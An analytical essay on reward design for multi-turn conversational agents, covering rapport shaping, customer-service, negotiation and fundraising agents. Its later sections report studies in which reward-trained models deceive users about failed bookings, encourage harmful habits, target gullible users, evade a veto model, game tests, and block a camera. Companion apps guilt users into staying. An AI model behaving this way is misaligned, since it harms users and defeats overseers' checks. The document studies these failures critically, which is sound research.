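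The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. When GRPO assigns a conversation's total reward to every turn, shaping has no effect, because it adds the same −Φ₀ to every conversation in the group and subtracting the group average removes it. In an algorithm that uses the return from each turn onward, the rating at that turn acts as a baseline, which reduces noise if the rating is a reasonable forecast of that return. PPO already learns such a forecast, so shaping should help it most early in training, before its value function is accurate.

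The judge also has to rate the state of the relationship and let the program compute the change. If the judge is asked directly how much each turn improved rapport, its ratings of gains and losses need not cancel out. If it gives each harmless remark +0.02, a conversation of twenty such remarks earns an extra 0.4, so the agent is again rewarded for talking more. Taking differences of SocialRL's scores for relational attunement wouldn't work either, because those scores measure how tactful each utterance is, and a tactful remark after another tactful remark would earn nothing. A better choice for Φ would be the rating Wang and colleagues use in their tests, which measures how the partner's opinion has changed since the start, though it would have to be run after every turn.

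### Keeping the final rating

If the designer does not set the final rating to zero, the shaping rewards add γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀ in the three-turn example. The agent cannot influence Φ₀, but it can influence Φ₃, so rapport at the end becomes a goal in its own right. In the last column of the table, this brings back all the problems of the bonus, because the rating there counts turns of small talk. A rating of how warm the person feels would work better. If warmth levels off after two turns, a third turn of small talk adds nothing, so the agent has no reason to continue it.

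The purpose of emotional support is to leave the person feeling better, so the reward should count their state at the end of the conversation. MICA's turn rewards add up to the user's total improvement, as do the changes in mood that EIBench rewards, before centring. A charity may also have good reason to count final rapport, because its dealings with the person continue after the conversation. Suppose 30 percent of people who finish at a warmth of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) give again next year, compared with 10 percent of those who finish at 0.3. If warmth causes the difference, an extra 0.5 of warmth is worth 0.2 of a donation, so the final rating should have a weight of 0.4. If generous people are simply warmer to begin with, the right weight is lower. A password-reset service may find that nothing depends on callers' warmth afterwards, in which case it can use rapport to guide learning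 and set the final rating to zero.

Too high a weight on rapport can stop the agent from pursuing its goal. Suppose that asking for money lowers the person's warmth by 0.3 on average. With a weight of 0.4, this lowers the agent's reward by 0.12, far less than the expected donation of 0.5, so it asks. With a weight of 2, the reduction is 0.6, and the agent does better to end the conversation warmly without mentioning the charity. Asking stops being worthwhile at a weight of about 1.67. Wang and colleagues list over-compromise among the remaining faults of their own agents and suggest a floor for the goal as a remedy. A simple version for the donation agent would be to count final rapport only in conversations where it has asked.

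## What multi-turn strategies have trained agents learned?

An agent can raise its score without changing how it opens a conversation, for example by wording its request better or accepting a fair offer sooner. Transcripts can also be misleading. In SocialRL's board-game case, the partner happened to invite the proposal that earned the goal score. To show that an agent has learned an early strategy, researchers have to compare its first turns with those of the same model before training. Few have counted what agents do in those turns, so much of the evidence comes from selected transcripts and from tests that remove one part of the reward.

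### Asking about the user first

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained agents to find out who they are talking to. One of their two environments is Education Dialogue, the teacher and student setting from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. The win rates in that earlier paper didn't show whether the teacher had learned to ask how the student likes to learn. In the other environment, a fitness adviser talks to a simulated user with a hidden profile that includes age, personality and injuries, then recommends an exercise strategy. The outcome reward depends on whether the recommendation suits the profile.

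An outcome reward can fail to teach such questions when most users are alike. Suppose 80 percent of students prefer stories and 20 percent prefer hands-on work. A teacher who always tells stories satisfies 80 percent. A teacher who asks about preferences but hasn't yet learned to use the answers does no better, so asking earns no extra reward, and a teacher who never asks can't learn to use the answers.

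Wan and colleagues therefore reward the question itself. A user model estimates how likely each type of user is, given the conversation so far, and the agent earns the improvement in that estimate:

curiosity reward = γ × accuracy after the turn − accuracy before the turn

In the simplest case, accuracy is the probability that the user model assigns to the user's true type. It can be computed during training because the simulated user has a known profile. Suppose the student prefers hands-on work, and the model initially gives that type a probability of 0.20. The teacher asks a question, and the student replies "Can we build something?", which 80 percent of hands-on students would say but only 5 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hands-on student rises to 0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.80. Without discounting, the question earns a reward of 0.60, the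 increase in accuracy. A lecture that every student answers with "okay" earns no reward because the reply leaves the probability unchanged.

The agents learned to ask about the user in their first turn. In the fitness task, agents trained only by imitation recommended the right strategy in 54 percent of conversations. Multi-turn RLHF that rewarded the outcome raised this to 68.5 percent, and Wan and colleagues report a further significant improvement with the curiosity reward. The users in both tasks were simulated.

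Conversations became longer when Wan and colleagues rewarded accuracy itself in every turn, rather than improvement in accuracy. In the example, an agent that asks immediately earns 0.80 in each of ten turns, or 8.0 in total, and would earn another 0.80 for an eleventh turn in which it learns nothing. With the reward for improvement, it earns 0.60 once and nothing afterwards.

The curiosity reward for improvement has the form of potential-based shaping, so its total does not depend on when the agent asks about the student's preference. The advantage of asking early must come from a better outcome, because a teacher who knows the preference from the start can use it for the whole lesson. The curiosity reward gives the agent immediate credit for asking, before it has learned to use the answer.

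### Investigating before paying compensation

A customer-service agent can please almost anyone by handing out money. In Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan describe InteractCS-RL, a training method that puts a price on doing so. Their agent handles complaints about food deliveries from simulated customers. With every reply, it decides whether to keep talking or issue a voucher. The credit for a turn, before normalisation, is

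final satisfaction + process score for this turn − λ × (1 if this turn issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

The simulated customer provides the satisfaction score, and a judge model provides the process score by checking the reply against principles such as sound logic, empathy and compliance with business rules. The training program raises λ (lambda), the penalty for a voucher, when more than 30 percent of conversations include one and lowers it when fewer do. The paper also describes needlessly long conversations as a drawback, but the formula does not penalize length. Conversations end after at most 15 rounds.

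The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter agent with the more difficult mix of customers.

| Training | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| Imitation | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Process score only | 2.42 | 41.2% |
| Satisfaction and process score, no charge | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| The same with a fixed charge | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| The same with an adjustable charge | 2.74 | 30.8% |

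The penalty for issuing vouchers accounts for only a small part of the drop in the voucher rate. The rate fell by 46.7 points in total, and training on the process score alone lowered it by 38.7 points, so the business rules in that score probably caused most of the drop. Adding the adjustable penalty lowered the rate by another 8 points, bringing it close to the target. Satisfaction was slightly higher with the penalty, but the difference of 0.14 is not much larger than the variation between test runs.

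In the transcripts, the agent asks questions rather than offering compensation right away. In one conversation, a customer complains that a crepe arrived cold. The agent asks for a photo, then asks how long after delivery the customer opened the package. The customer says ten minutes, which suggests the restaurant was at fault. The agent thanks the customer and promises to report the problem. It offers a small voucher only when the customer asks what can be done about the order. In another conversation, about a cold chocolate pudding, the agent asks whether the rest of the order was all right, learns that the customer only wants the restaurant to know, and issues no voucher.

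The early turns in these transcripts establish who is at fault and what the customer wants. The charge for vouchers applies only to the turn that issues one, so it can make the agent hold back a voucher but doesn't directly reward the investigation before it. Credit for the early questions comes from the final satisfaction and the process score. In its written reasoning, the agent also numbers its replies as phases of "appeasement", which suggests it was following a set procedure. Gao and colleagues don't count how often the agent investigated before and after training.

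The crepe conversation also shows that an agent can save money by waiting for the customer to ask for compensation, which has little to do with investigation. The agent knew enough to offer compensation one reply earlier but waited until the customer asked. A charge on every voucher, deserved or not, favours waiting because there is no charge for customers who never ask. The only term in the reward that counts against waiting is those customers' lower satisfaction.

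### Haggling with hotel managers

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, uses a language model to telephone hotel managers and persuade them to lower their room prices. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model with Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO). The agent's instructions give it a target price and a higher price it may still accept. It must state its purpose, explain the advantages of a lower price, ask for the manager's offer, and then try at most twice more to persuade the manager.

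The main reward is a preference score from a reward model, which learned from 6,632 examples, many with replies that human negotiators had chosen or improved. A judge model and a set of simple text rules then adjust this score:

reward = preference score × (1 ± E / 100)

E is the sum of the judge's and the rules' points, limited to between −100 and 100. The sign is plus for positive preference scores and minus for negative ones, so negative points always make the reward worse. If E is −30, a preference score of 2 falls to 1.4 and a score of −2 falls to −2.6. The judge can only deduct points:

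| What the agent does | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Ignores an agitated manager's feelings and pushes on | 5 |
| Fails to press a calm manager for a lower price | 5 |
| Offers help beyond its job, such as contacting a colleague | 20 |
| Accepts a price above the limit | 20 |
| Treats silence as agreement | 30 |
| Keeps negotiating after a clear yes | 30 |

Two of these deductions guard against a false close. An agent that takes silence for consent would record a deal that doesn't exist, and one that misses a clear yes could lose a deal it already has. But a deduction cannot turn a positive reward into a negative one. A reply that the reward model scores positively keeps 70 percent of its reward after a 30-point deduction and earns zero after a 100-point deduction. Training can still discourage such a reply if the alternatives score higher.

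REPO's reward has no term for whether the manager finally agrees. It scores one reply at a time, given the conversation so far, and the judge considers the agent's earlier mistakes only to avoid deducting for them again. REPO therefore differs from methods that reward an opening for the result it later leads to. Any long-range plan has to come from the procedure in the instructions or from the human negotiators whose preferences the reward model learned.

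The transcripts show the trained agent making richer arguments in the middle of the call. In one, the agent has asked the manager of an e-sports hotel for a price of 128 yuan and received no answer. A human annotator's reply simply repeats the request. The trained agent says that bookings have been disappointing, that nearby e-sports hotels have lowered their prices and that the hotel gets almost no exposure on the platform, then suggests trying the price for two days. Zeng and colleagues present this as better than the human reply. Yet under its instructions, the agent knows only the target price and the current price, and must not invent information. The paper lists over-promising and invented facts as things the agent must avoid, but the judge's published instructions include a 20-point deduction for promising extra services and none for unsupported claims about competitors.

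Three experts rated 30 complete conversations at 4.63 out of 5 on average for REPO, 4.30 for GRPO and 3.43 for the model before training. Training with ordinary PPO made the conversations worse. The comparison doesn't show whether the judge or the rules made the difference, because no version leaves out only one of them.

Fliggy also compared the REPO agent with its older, intent-based dialogue system in 9,653 real conversations. Hotels responded after the agent's first utterance in 58.86 percent of calls with REPO, compared with 46.72 percent with the older system. Price requests ended in agreement 25.26 percent of the time with REPO, compared with 19.32 percent with the older system. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

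These two numbers allow a rough check on whether the new agent was better at opening calls or at reaching agreement. If every call concerned a single price, the old system reached agreement in 41.4 percent of the calls in which the hotel responded (19.32 / 46.72), and the new one in 42.9 percent (25.26 / 58.86). Nearly all of the gain could then come from more managers staying on the line after the opening. The calculation is approximate, because a call can cover several prices and the managers who respond only to the new agent may be harder or easier to persuade. It also doesn't measure the effect of REPO's training, because the older system was a different kind of program and Zeng and colleagues didn't test the untrained language model on real calls.

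### Promises that donors take back

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a fundraising agent at KDDI Research, a Japanese telecommunications laboratory, and penalized it when a donor agreed to give but then didn't. The work builds on PersuasionForGood, a set of 1,017 online conversations in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children. Each participant received two dollars and could donate some of it.

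The agent chooses among 27 strategies, such as an appeal to the charity's credibility or praise for the user. A retrieval program then finds a suitable sentence from the collection. At each turn, a second network estimates the user's personality as a list of 81 numbers, which the agent takes into account. A small language model plays the donor in conversations of at most ten turns. The reward is

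0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

(The printed formula repeats the change-of-mind signal where the agreement signal should be, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

If each signal is either 0 or 1, a promise followed by a donation earns a reward of 0.8, a broken promise earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and a refusal earns 0. So even with the penalty, the agent earns more from a broken promise than from a refusal. The penalty's weight would have to be at least 0.4 to remove that advantage. The penalty is needed because the reward counts the promise as well as the donation. If it counted only the donation, a broken promise and a refusal would earn the same reward.

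The definition of a change of mind also causes a problem. In the description of the data, it covers people who agreed to donate but didn't, and people who donated without having agreed. If the penalty uses the same definition, it punishes the agent for the second group's donations.

Zeng and colleagues ran 240 simulated conversations for each version of the agent. The version with the penalty and the personality estimates had the lowest total for changes of mind and the highest for donations. The version without the penalty came second on donations. But small networks predicted these totals from the dialogue, and their predictions are poor, so an agent can raise a total without changing what a donor would do. On human conversations, the networks explained 15.5 percent of the variance in donations, 6.3 percent for changes of mind and 1.5 percent for agreement, which was not significantly different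 from zero.

The simulated donor is also flawed. In the published example, the agent asks how much the donor would like to give, and the donor replies "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and explains how many children this could feed. The language model simulating the donor has produced a line that belongs to the fundraiser, and the system labels it as an offer of a donation.

It is also doubtful that the early turns changed. In the training conversations, the agent opened with one of a few prepared greetings and used prepared answers or database entries to respond to direct questions about the charity. Zeng and colleagues don't report which strategies the agent chose early or late. The lower total for changes of mind might come from more patient persuasion, a different way of asking for the amount, or only a different effect on the predictor.

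Hindsight regeneration, a method from November 2024, is another way to learn from old conversations. A language model reads a finished dialogue, looks for a point where a different reply would have worked better, and rewrites the conversation from there. The agent then learns by offline reinforcement learning, which means it trains on a fixed set of conversations and holds no new ones. The rewritten conversations can include approaches that none of the original speakers tried. But a language model also writes the other person's reactions, so a trainer would have to try these approaches on real people to find out whether they work.

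### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single language model plays everyone in the conversation. The method, OMAR, gives each copy of the model a different character and goal. All copies speak at the same time and see each other's remarks in the next turn. Each copy receives a reward at the end, and training updates the model they share, so its partners and opponents improve along with it.

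In SOTOPIA, GPT-5 scores OMAR's agent on the seven dimensions, and the combined score is the reward. Each character speaks at most five times. After training, the agent held 100 conversations with the untrained model, and a judge scored it on five behaviours that were not part of the reward, including empathy, persuasion and seeking a compromise. It did better on these than both the untrained model and an agent trained with SOTOPIA-RL, with a particularly large gain in seeking a compromise.

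Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that cooperation can emerge from training on competing goals. The result is less surprising because the reward includes the relationship between the characters and gives partial credit for partly achieved goals, so an agent that concedes a little and stays on good terms can earn more than one that holds out and gets nothing. The model also began with supervised training on example conversations, and the comparison does not separate the effect of those examples from that of reinforcement learning.

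One of the behaviours is worded as a plan across time. A character who wants fried chicken tells a friend on a diet, "I promise we'll go to a salad bar together tomorrow". The promise helps to secure agreement now, but the conversation ends before tomorrow comes. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent keeps its word, so the agent loses nothing by making promises about the future. KDDI's penalty covers only the donor's broken promises, and no system here penalises the agent for breaking its own.

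The second test was Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers. In each round, the players discuss whom to suspect and vote someone out. Players on the winning side earn 1 and those on the losing side earn 0, but a player who is voted out early gets only 75 percent of the reward. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55 to 72 percent. Jiang and colleagues also counted behaviours:

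| Behaviour | Players who survived | Players voted out |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf conceals its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf supports another werewolf | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects a player with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

Such counts are rare, but these compare survivors with losers, not the model before and after training. Concealing its identity may help a werewolf survive, or a werewolf that nobody suspects may find it easier to stay concealed. The rise in the win rate shows that training improved the werewolves' play, but not which behaviour was responsible.

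The discount for early elimination also affects which strategy is best. Suppose a werewolf can raise its team's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.75 by drawing suspicion onto itself and being eliminated. After the discount, its expected reward is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, compared with 0.60 if it stays hidden. The reward therefore favours staying hidden, even though the team would win more often with the sacrifice. The sacrifice gives a higher expected reward only if it raises the team's chance of winning above 0.80.

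Rewarding only the final result was not enough to train these agents. One side must win the game, so even a player who talks nonsense gets credit if their side wins. The models repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages, and training collapsed unless the researchers intervened. They used GPT-5 to check every utterance for naturalness, reasoning and format, set the turn's reward to zero if it failed, and stopped training when too many turns failed. The check makes the reward path-dependent, but it doesn't cover honesty, since lying is part of the game.

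### Charging for broken promises, gifts and time

The agents in these studies worked on different tasks, so their results cannot show how one strategy would fare under another system's reward. Extending the donation example with invented numbers makes that comparison possible. Suppose the agent has four plans: press for an answer at once, chat for one turn and then ask, chat for eight turns and then ask, or chat for one turn and offer a gift with the request.

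| Plan | Turns | Person agrees | Person pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at once | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Short chat, then ask | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Long chat, then ask | 9 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Short chat and a gift | 2 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Everyone who pays has agreed first. The next table starts with a reward of 1 for agreement and adds one penalty at a time, ignoring discounting. The penalties are 1 for a broken promise, 0.20 for a gift and 0.02 for each turn.

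| Plan | Agreement only | Plus charge for broken promises | Plus charge for gifts | Plus charge for turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press at once | **0.70** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Short chat, then ask | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.46** |
| Long chat, then ask | 0.60 | 0.56 | **0.56** | 0.38 |
| Short chat and a gift | 0.66 | **0.62** | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Each added penalty changes the agent's best strategy. Penalizing broken promises leads it to switch from pressure to gifts. Penalizing gifts as well leads it to prolong the conversation instead. A short conversation becomes the best strategy only when time is penalized too.

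The size of each penalty matters too. With a penalty of half the cost of a broken promise, the ratio in KDDI's reward, pressing at once would score 0.50 and the short chat 0.525, so a slightly more persuasive form of pressure would again score highest. With a penalty of 0.005 per turn, the long chat would still beat the short one, by 0.515 to 0.49. To set the per-turn penalty sensibly, the charity would need to know how much a minute of the donor's time is worth, and to whom.

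None of the systems deducts reward for time in this way. KDDI's agent has at most ten turns, Meituan's has 15 rounds, and OMAR's characters can speak five times each. A limit rules out the longest plans but doesn't penalize turns within it. With a limit of ten turns, the long chat in the example would still be the best plan after the deduction for gifts. Fliggy instead instructs its agent to avoid off-topic small talk and stop after two attempts at persuasion. This keeps the calls short, but it also prevents the agent from learning whether a little small talk would help.

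## When does rewarded rapport become manipulation?

Suppose two fundraising agents both raise the chance of a donation from 0.30 to 0.50. One asks what the person cares about and describes the part of the charity's work that fits. The other claims to have had a lonely day and hints that a donation would cheer it up. A reward based on donations treats both approaches equally, and a judge model that scores warmth might rate the second higher. Sincerity and the person's interests affect training only if they change the score.

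The argument applies only when both kinds of rapport raise the score. If most people hung up on the lonely agent, training would teach it to stop. How serious the problem is depends on how often exploitation raises the score, and on whether a model that starts out well behaved will resist exploiting people when it does.

Another objection is that rapport with a purpose is ordinary and often good. A nurse chats with a nervous patient before an injection, and the chat helps whether or not the nurse feels like talking. A teacher who learns that a student likes to build things gives a better lesson. Negotiators who get on well find it easier to tell each other what they need. All of them use warmth to get a result, so an ulterior purpose or a lack of feeling can't be what makes rapport manipulative.

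### A working criterion

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older definition, in which an agent manipulates users into giving feedback that raises its reward but not their utility. The definition doesn't explain what "manipulate" means, but it does offer a test based on who benefits. That test alone is too broad because it can also cover hard bargaining, which is not manipulation. For example, when Fliggy's agent persuades a hotel manager to lower a room price, the agent gains and the manager may lose.

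In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) study one means of manipulation, messages that play on an emotion such as guilt just after a user says goodbye, to try to override the decision to leave. Together, the two sources suggest a working criterion. An agent manipulates people when it gets them to do something that raises its reward without serving their own aims, and does so by misleading them or by using their emotions to override their judgement. Misleading people includes leaving out what they need to know.

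By this criterion, the teacher's question is not manipulative, since it serves the student. The agent that claims to be lonely is manipulative, because the person makes a sacrifice to relieve a loneliness that the agent made up. A white lie that really helps someone is dishonest but not manipulative in this sense. The criterion is hard to apply automatically, because a transcript often shows what the agent said but not what the person wanted.

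### Training on users' approval

Williams and colleagues tested whether a well-behaved model stays that way when bad behaviour pays. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and rewarded it for the approval of simulated users. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations served as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and the agent learned from every reply in them. (The training method, KTO, needs only such thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.)

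| Environment | Situation | Agent replies | What the trained agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | 1 | Encouraged it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | 2 | Claimed success, or talked the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication | 2 | Left out the risks, so that more users took the step |
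| Political-questions | The user's question reveals a political view | 1 | Agreed, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model behaved well except for some poor advice in the action-advice environment. Within a few rounds of training it behaved harmfully in all four environments, and it became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy-talk conversation, a chef who has survived an overdose wonders about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained agent calls it a great idea. A good reply would have held a boundary, which was the skill the trained agent in EIBench was worst at.

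Williams and colleagues also let the models write private notes before replying. Some notes fit deliberate manipulation, but in most of them the models simply justified whatever training had rewarded. The notes may not reflect what produced the replies. Still, they give little reason to think an agent must intend to deceive before it learns to deceive.

Action-advice is the environment closest to rewarding whole conversations, because the agent's advice affects a later rating. After the first reply, a language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program decides at random, with that probability, whether the user does. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which can lead them to rate the rest of the conversation higher. In an invented example, users who go ahead give the second reply a 9, and users who hold back give it a 6.

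| First reply | Its own rating | Chance that the user goes ahead | Average rating of the second reply | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 7 | 0.30 | 6.9 | 6.95 |
| Encourages | 6 | 0.80 | 8.4 | 7.20 |

Scoring the whole conversation rewards the encouragement, whereas scoring each reply on its own rating would reward the warning. The donation agent learned to open with small talk in the same way, but here an agent learns to tell a transplant patient that missing a dose won't matter much.

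Williams and colleagues concede that harmful actions turn out well for users in this environment more consistently than is realistic. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. Their results show that training on delayed approval can teach a model to give harmful advice, but not that longer conversations make the problem worse.

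The habits carried over to other tasks. The agent trained on action-advice also lied about bookings, although it had never practised booking tasks. On those tasks it earned 93 percent as much reward as an agent trained on bookings, compared with 35 percent for the original model.

### When few users are susceptible

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for therapy-talk, since many people who ask for help with a drinking problem would resent encouragement to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2 percent of users responded well to bad behaviour. The agent could read a short note on each user's background, and the notes for these users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

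The agent learned to treat gullible and independent users differently. In one test, it talked to two versions of a man who shouts at his staff and his wife. It praised the independent version for facing his anger and asked what caused it, but told the gullible version to shout more often.

How well the agent can identify susceptible users matters more than how many there are. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers everyone else's by 4. If the agent cannot tell who is susceptible, encouraging everyone raises its average rating only if more than half of users are susceptible. If 2 percent are, the odds that a given user is susceptible are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. But if the agent can detect a trait that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others, a user with that trait is more likely than not to be susceptible, and encouraging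 only users with the trait raises the average rating.

The trait that identifies susceptible users need not be related to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were susceptible and liked red, while the others liked blue. The agent learned to exploit the susceptible users even faster than it had when given descriptions of character. When the opening messages gave little or no clue, the agent could use the user's next reply to tell the groups apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and in 20 percent of the others. The answer to an early question can therefore reveal how to exploit someone as well as how to help them, and the curiosity reward of Wan and colleagues would encourage both kinds of question.

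Williams and colleagues also trained three sizes of Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, and conclude that a variety of safety-trained models learn to exploit users' feedback. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 both date from 2024, and experiments on models of this generation cannot show whether a stronger model would retain its safety training better or identify susceptible users more quickly.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

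The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the agent in therapy-talk remained about as harmful, though it looked safer on standard tests. In the table, lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Probability of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
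| Therapy-talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2 percent susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would choose the last model, which encourages addicts, over the original, which does not. The developer also could not distinguish the model that targets 2 percent of users from the original, because the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the targeting.

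The second safeguard was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the agent could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined.

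In booking-assistance, the veto stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent then learned to talk people out of booking. When the ticket system failed for a customer who was worried about reading subtitles at a film festival, the agent agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The veto model's input included the error, and its instructions were to treat hiding it as deception, but it still let many such conversations through.

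In therapy-talk and political-questions, the agent became harmful even though the veto model detected the harmful conversations. A likely reason is that the training program still picked the highest-rated of the remaining conversations. If users like validation, those will be the most validating conversations the veto allows, and each round of training will move the agent closer to that limit.

### Warmth without a reward

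Warmth can make a model less reliable even when the model isn't rewarded for pleasing people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to write warmer replies. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, instead of reinforcement learning, so the training involved no conversation scores. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the examples were 3,667 replies from real conversations, rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content.

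The published abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote "up to 30% less accurate" in a press text, which is a different quantity. If a model goes from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 20, its error rate rises by 10 percentage points, its errors double, and its accuracy falls by 11 percent. The average effect in the preprint is also smaller than the abstract's range, at 7.4 percentage points on plain questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points.

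Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained two of the models to be colder, using the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than before to 3 points higher, so retraining itself does not explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

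These errors are not manipulation by the working criterion, because the model gains nothing from them. They suggest that a model that learns warmth from human writing also learns to agree, since people often soften the truth to avoid conflict. An agent that learns warmth through a reward for rapport might pick up the same habit before it finds any way to exploit the reward. The experiment does not test this, and a reward that also counted accuracy could discourage the habit.

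### Companions that resist a goodbye

Rewards for engagement raise the same problem, since time spent in a conversation is weak evidence that the person wanted to stay. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user of six companion apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. PolyBuzz used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving in 59 percent of its replies to the goodbye, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, an app for mental wellbeing, never did. The average was 37 percent for the first five apps and 31 percent for all six.

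Researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
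| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

A reward for time spent would favour every one of these replies over a polite goodbye, and the promise of one more thing would earn six times as much. People stayed for that promise out of curiosity and answered the other replies out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. Three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go. One weakness of the study is that a pop-up told people to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue.

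The promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The tactic therefore needs little rapport, and the result is better evidence about rewarding engagement than about rewarding warmth.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of either. Their figures do not fit any simple explanation based on training. Williams and colleagues point out that the company behind Chai has published research on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish supports the case for rapport by showing that a friendly companion can let people leave. But it also sold no paid extras, so we cannot separate the effect of its purpose from that of its business model.

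### Penalising dishonest turns

A trainer can penalize a dishonest turn, such as the false claim about volunteering in the donation example, so heavily that it never increases the total reward, whatever the result. KDDI's penalty for a change of mind depends instead on what the donor does.

The main drawback of penalising lies, as the experience with bookings shows, is that it can push an agent towards other kinds of manipulation. Suppose users give an average rating of 4 to an honest report of a booking error, 6 to a reply that talks them out of booking, and 9 to a false confirmation. Deducting 6 for lying lowers the false confirmation to 3, so the agent now scores highest by talking users out of booking. A penalty also covers only the dishonesty that the judge recognises, and an agent can leave out the risks of skipping a dose without saying anything false.

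Whether the penalty also suppresses legitimate rapport depends on how strict the judge is. Friendly conversation contains many small untruths, such as an agent saying that it is delighted or that it loves hiking too. A judge that flags all of them will make the agent stiff, but one that allows them all may also allow the lonely fundraiser. Neither judge would penalize honest questions or truthful encouragement.

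### Rewarding foresight and ignoring results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose to cut the link between a reply and later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each step, the agent receives

credit = immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the result, of how much the step will help. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the rewards that follow. The agent can still make long plans, but only of a kind that the overseer can follow and expects to work.

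In the action-advice example, the warning has an immediate rating of 7 and the encouragement has a rating of 6. If an overseer who knows what the drug is for adds 3 points for the warning and none for the encouragement, the warning scores 10 and the encouragement 6. The happy rating in the second turn no longer affects the first reply.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, none of which was a conversation with users. In one, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, so it got a high measured reward for poor programs. Training with MONA led to better programs, though the measured reward was lower. In a toy grid world, an agent trained over a long horizon learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

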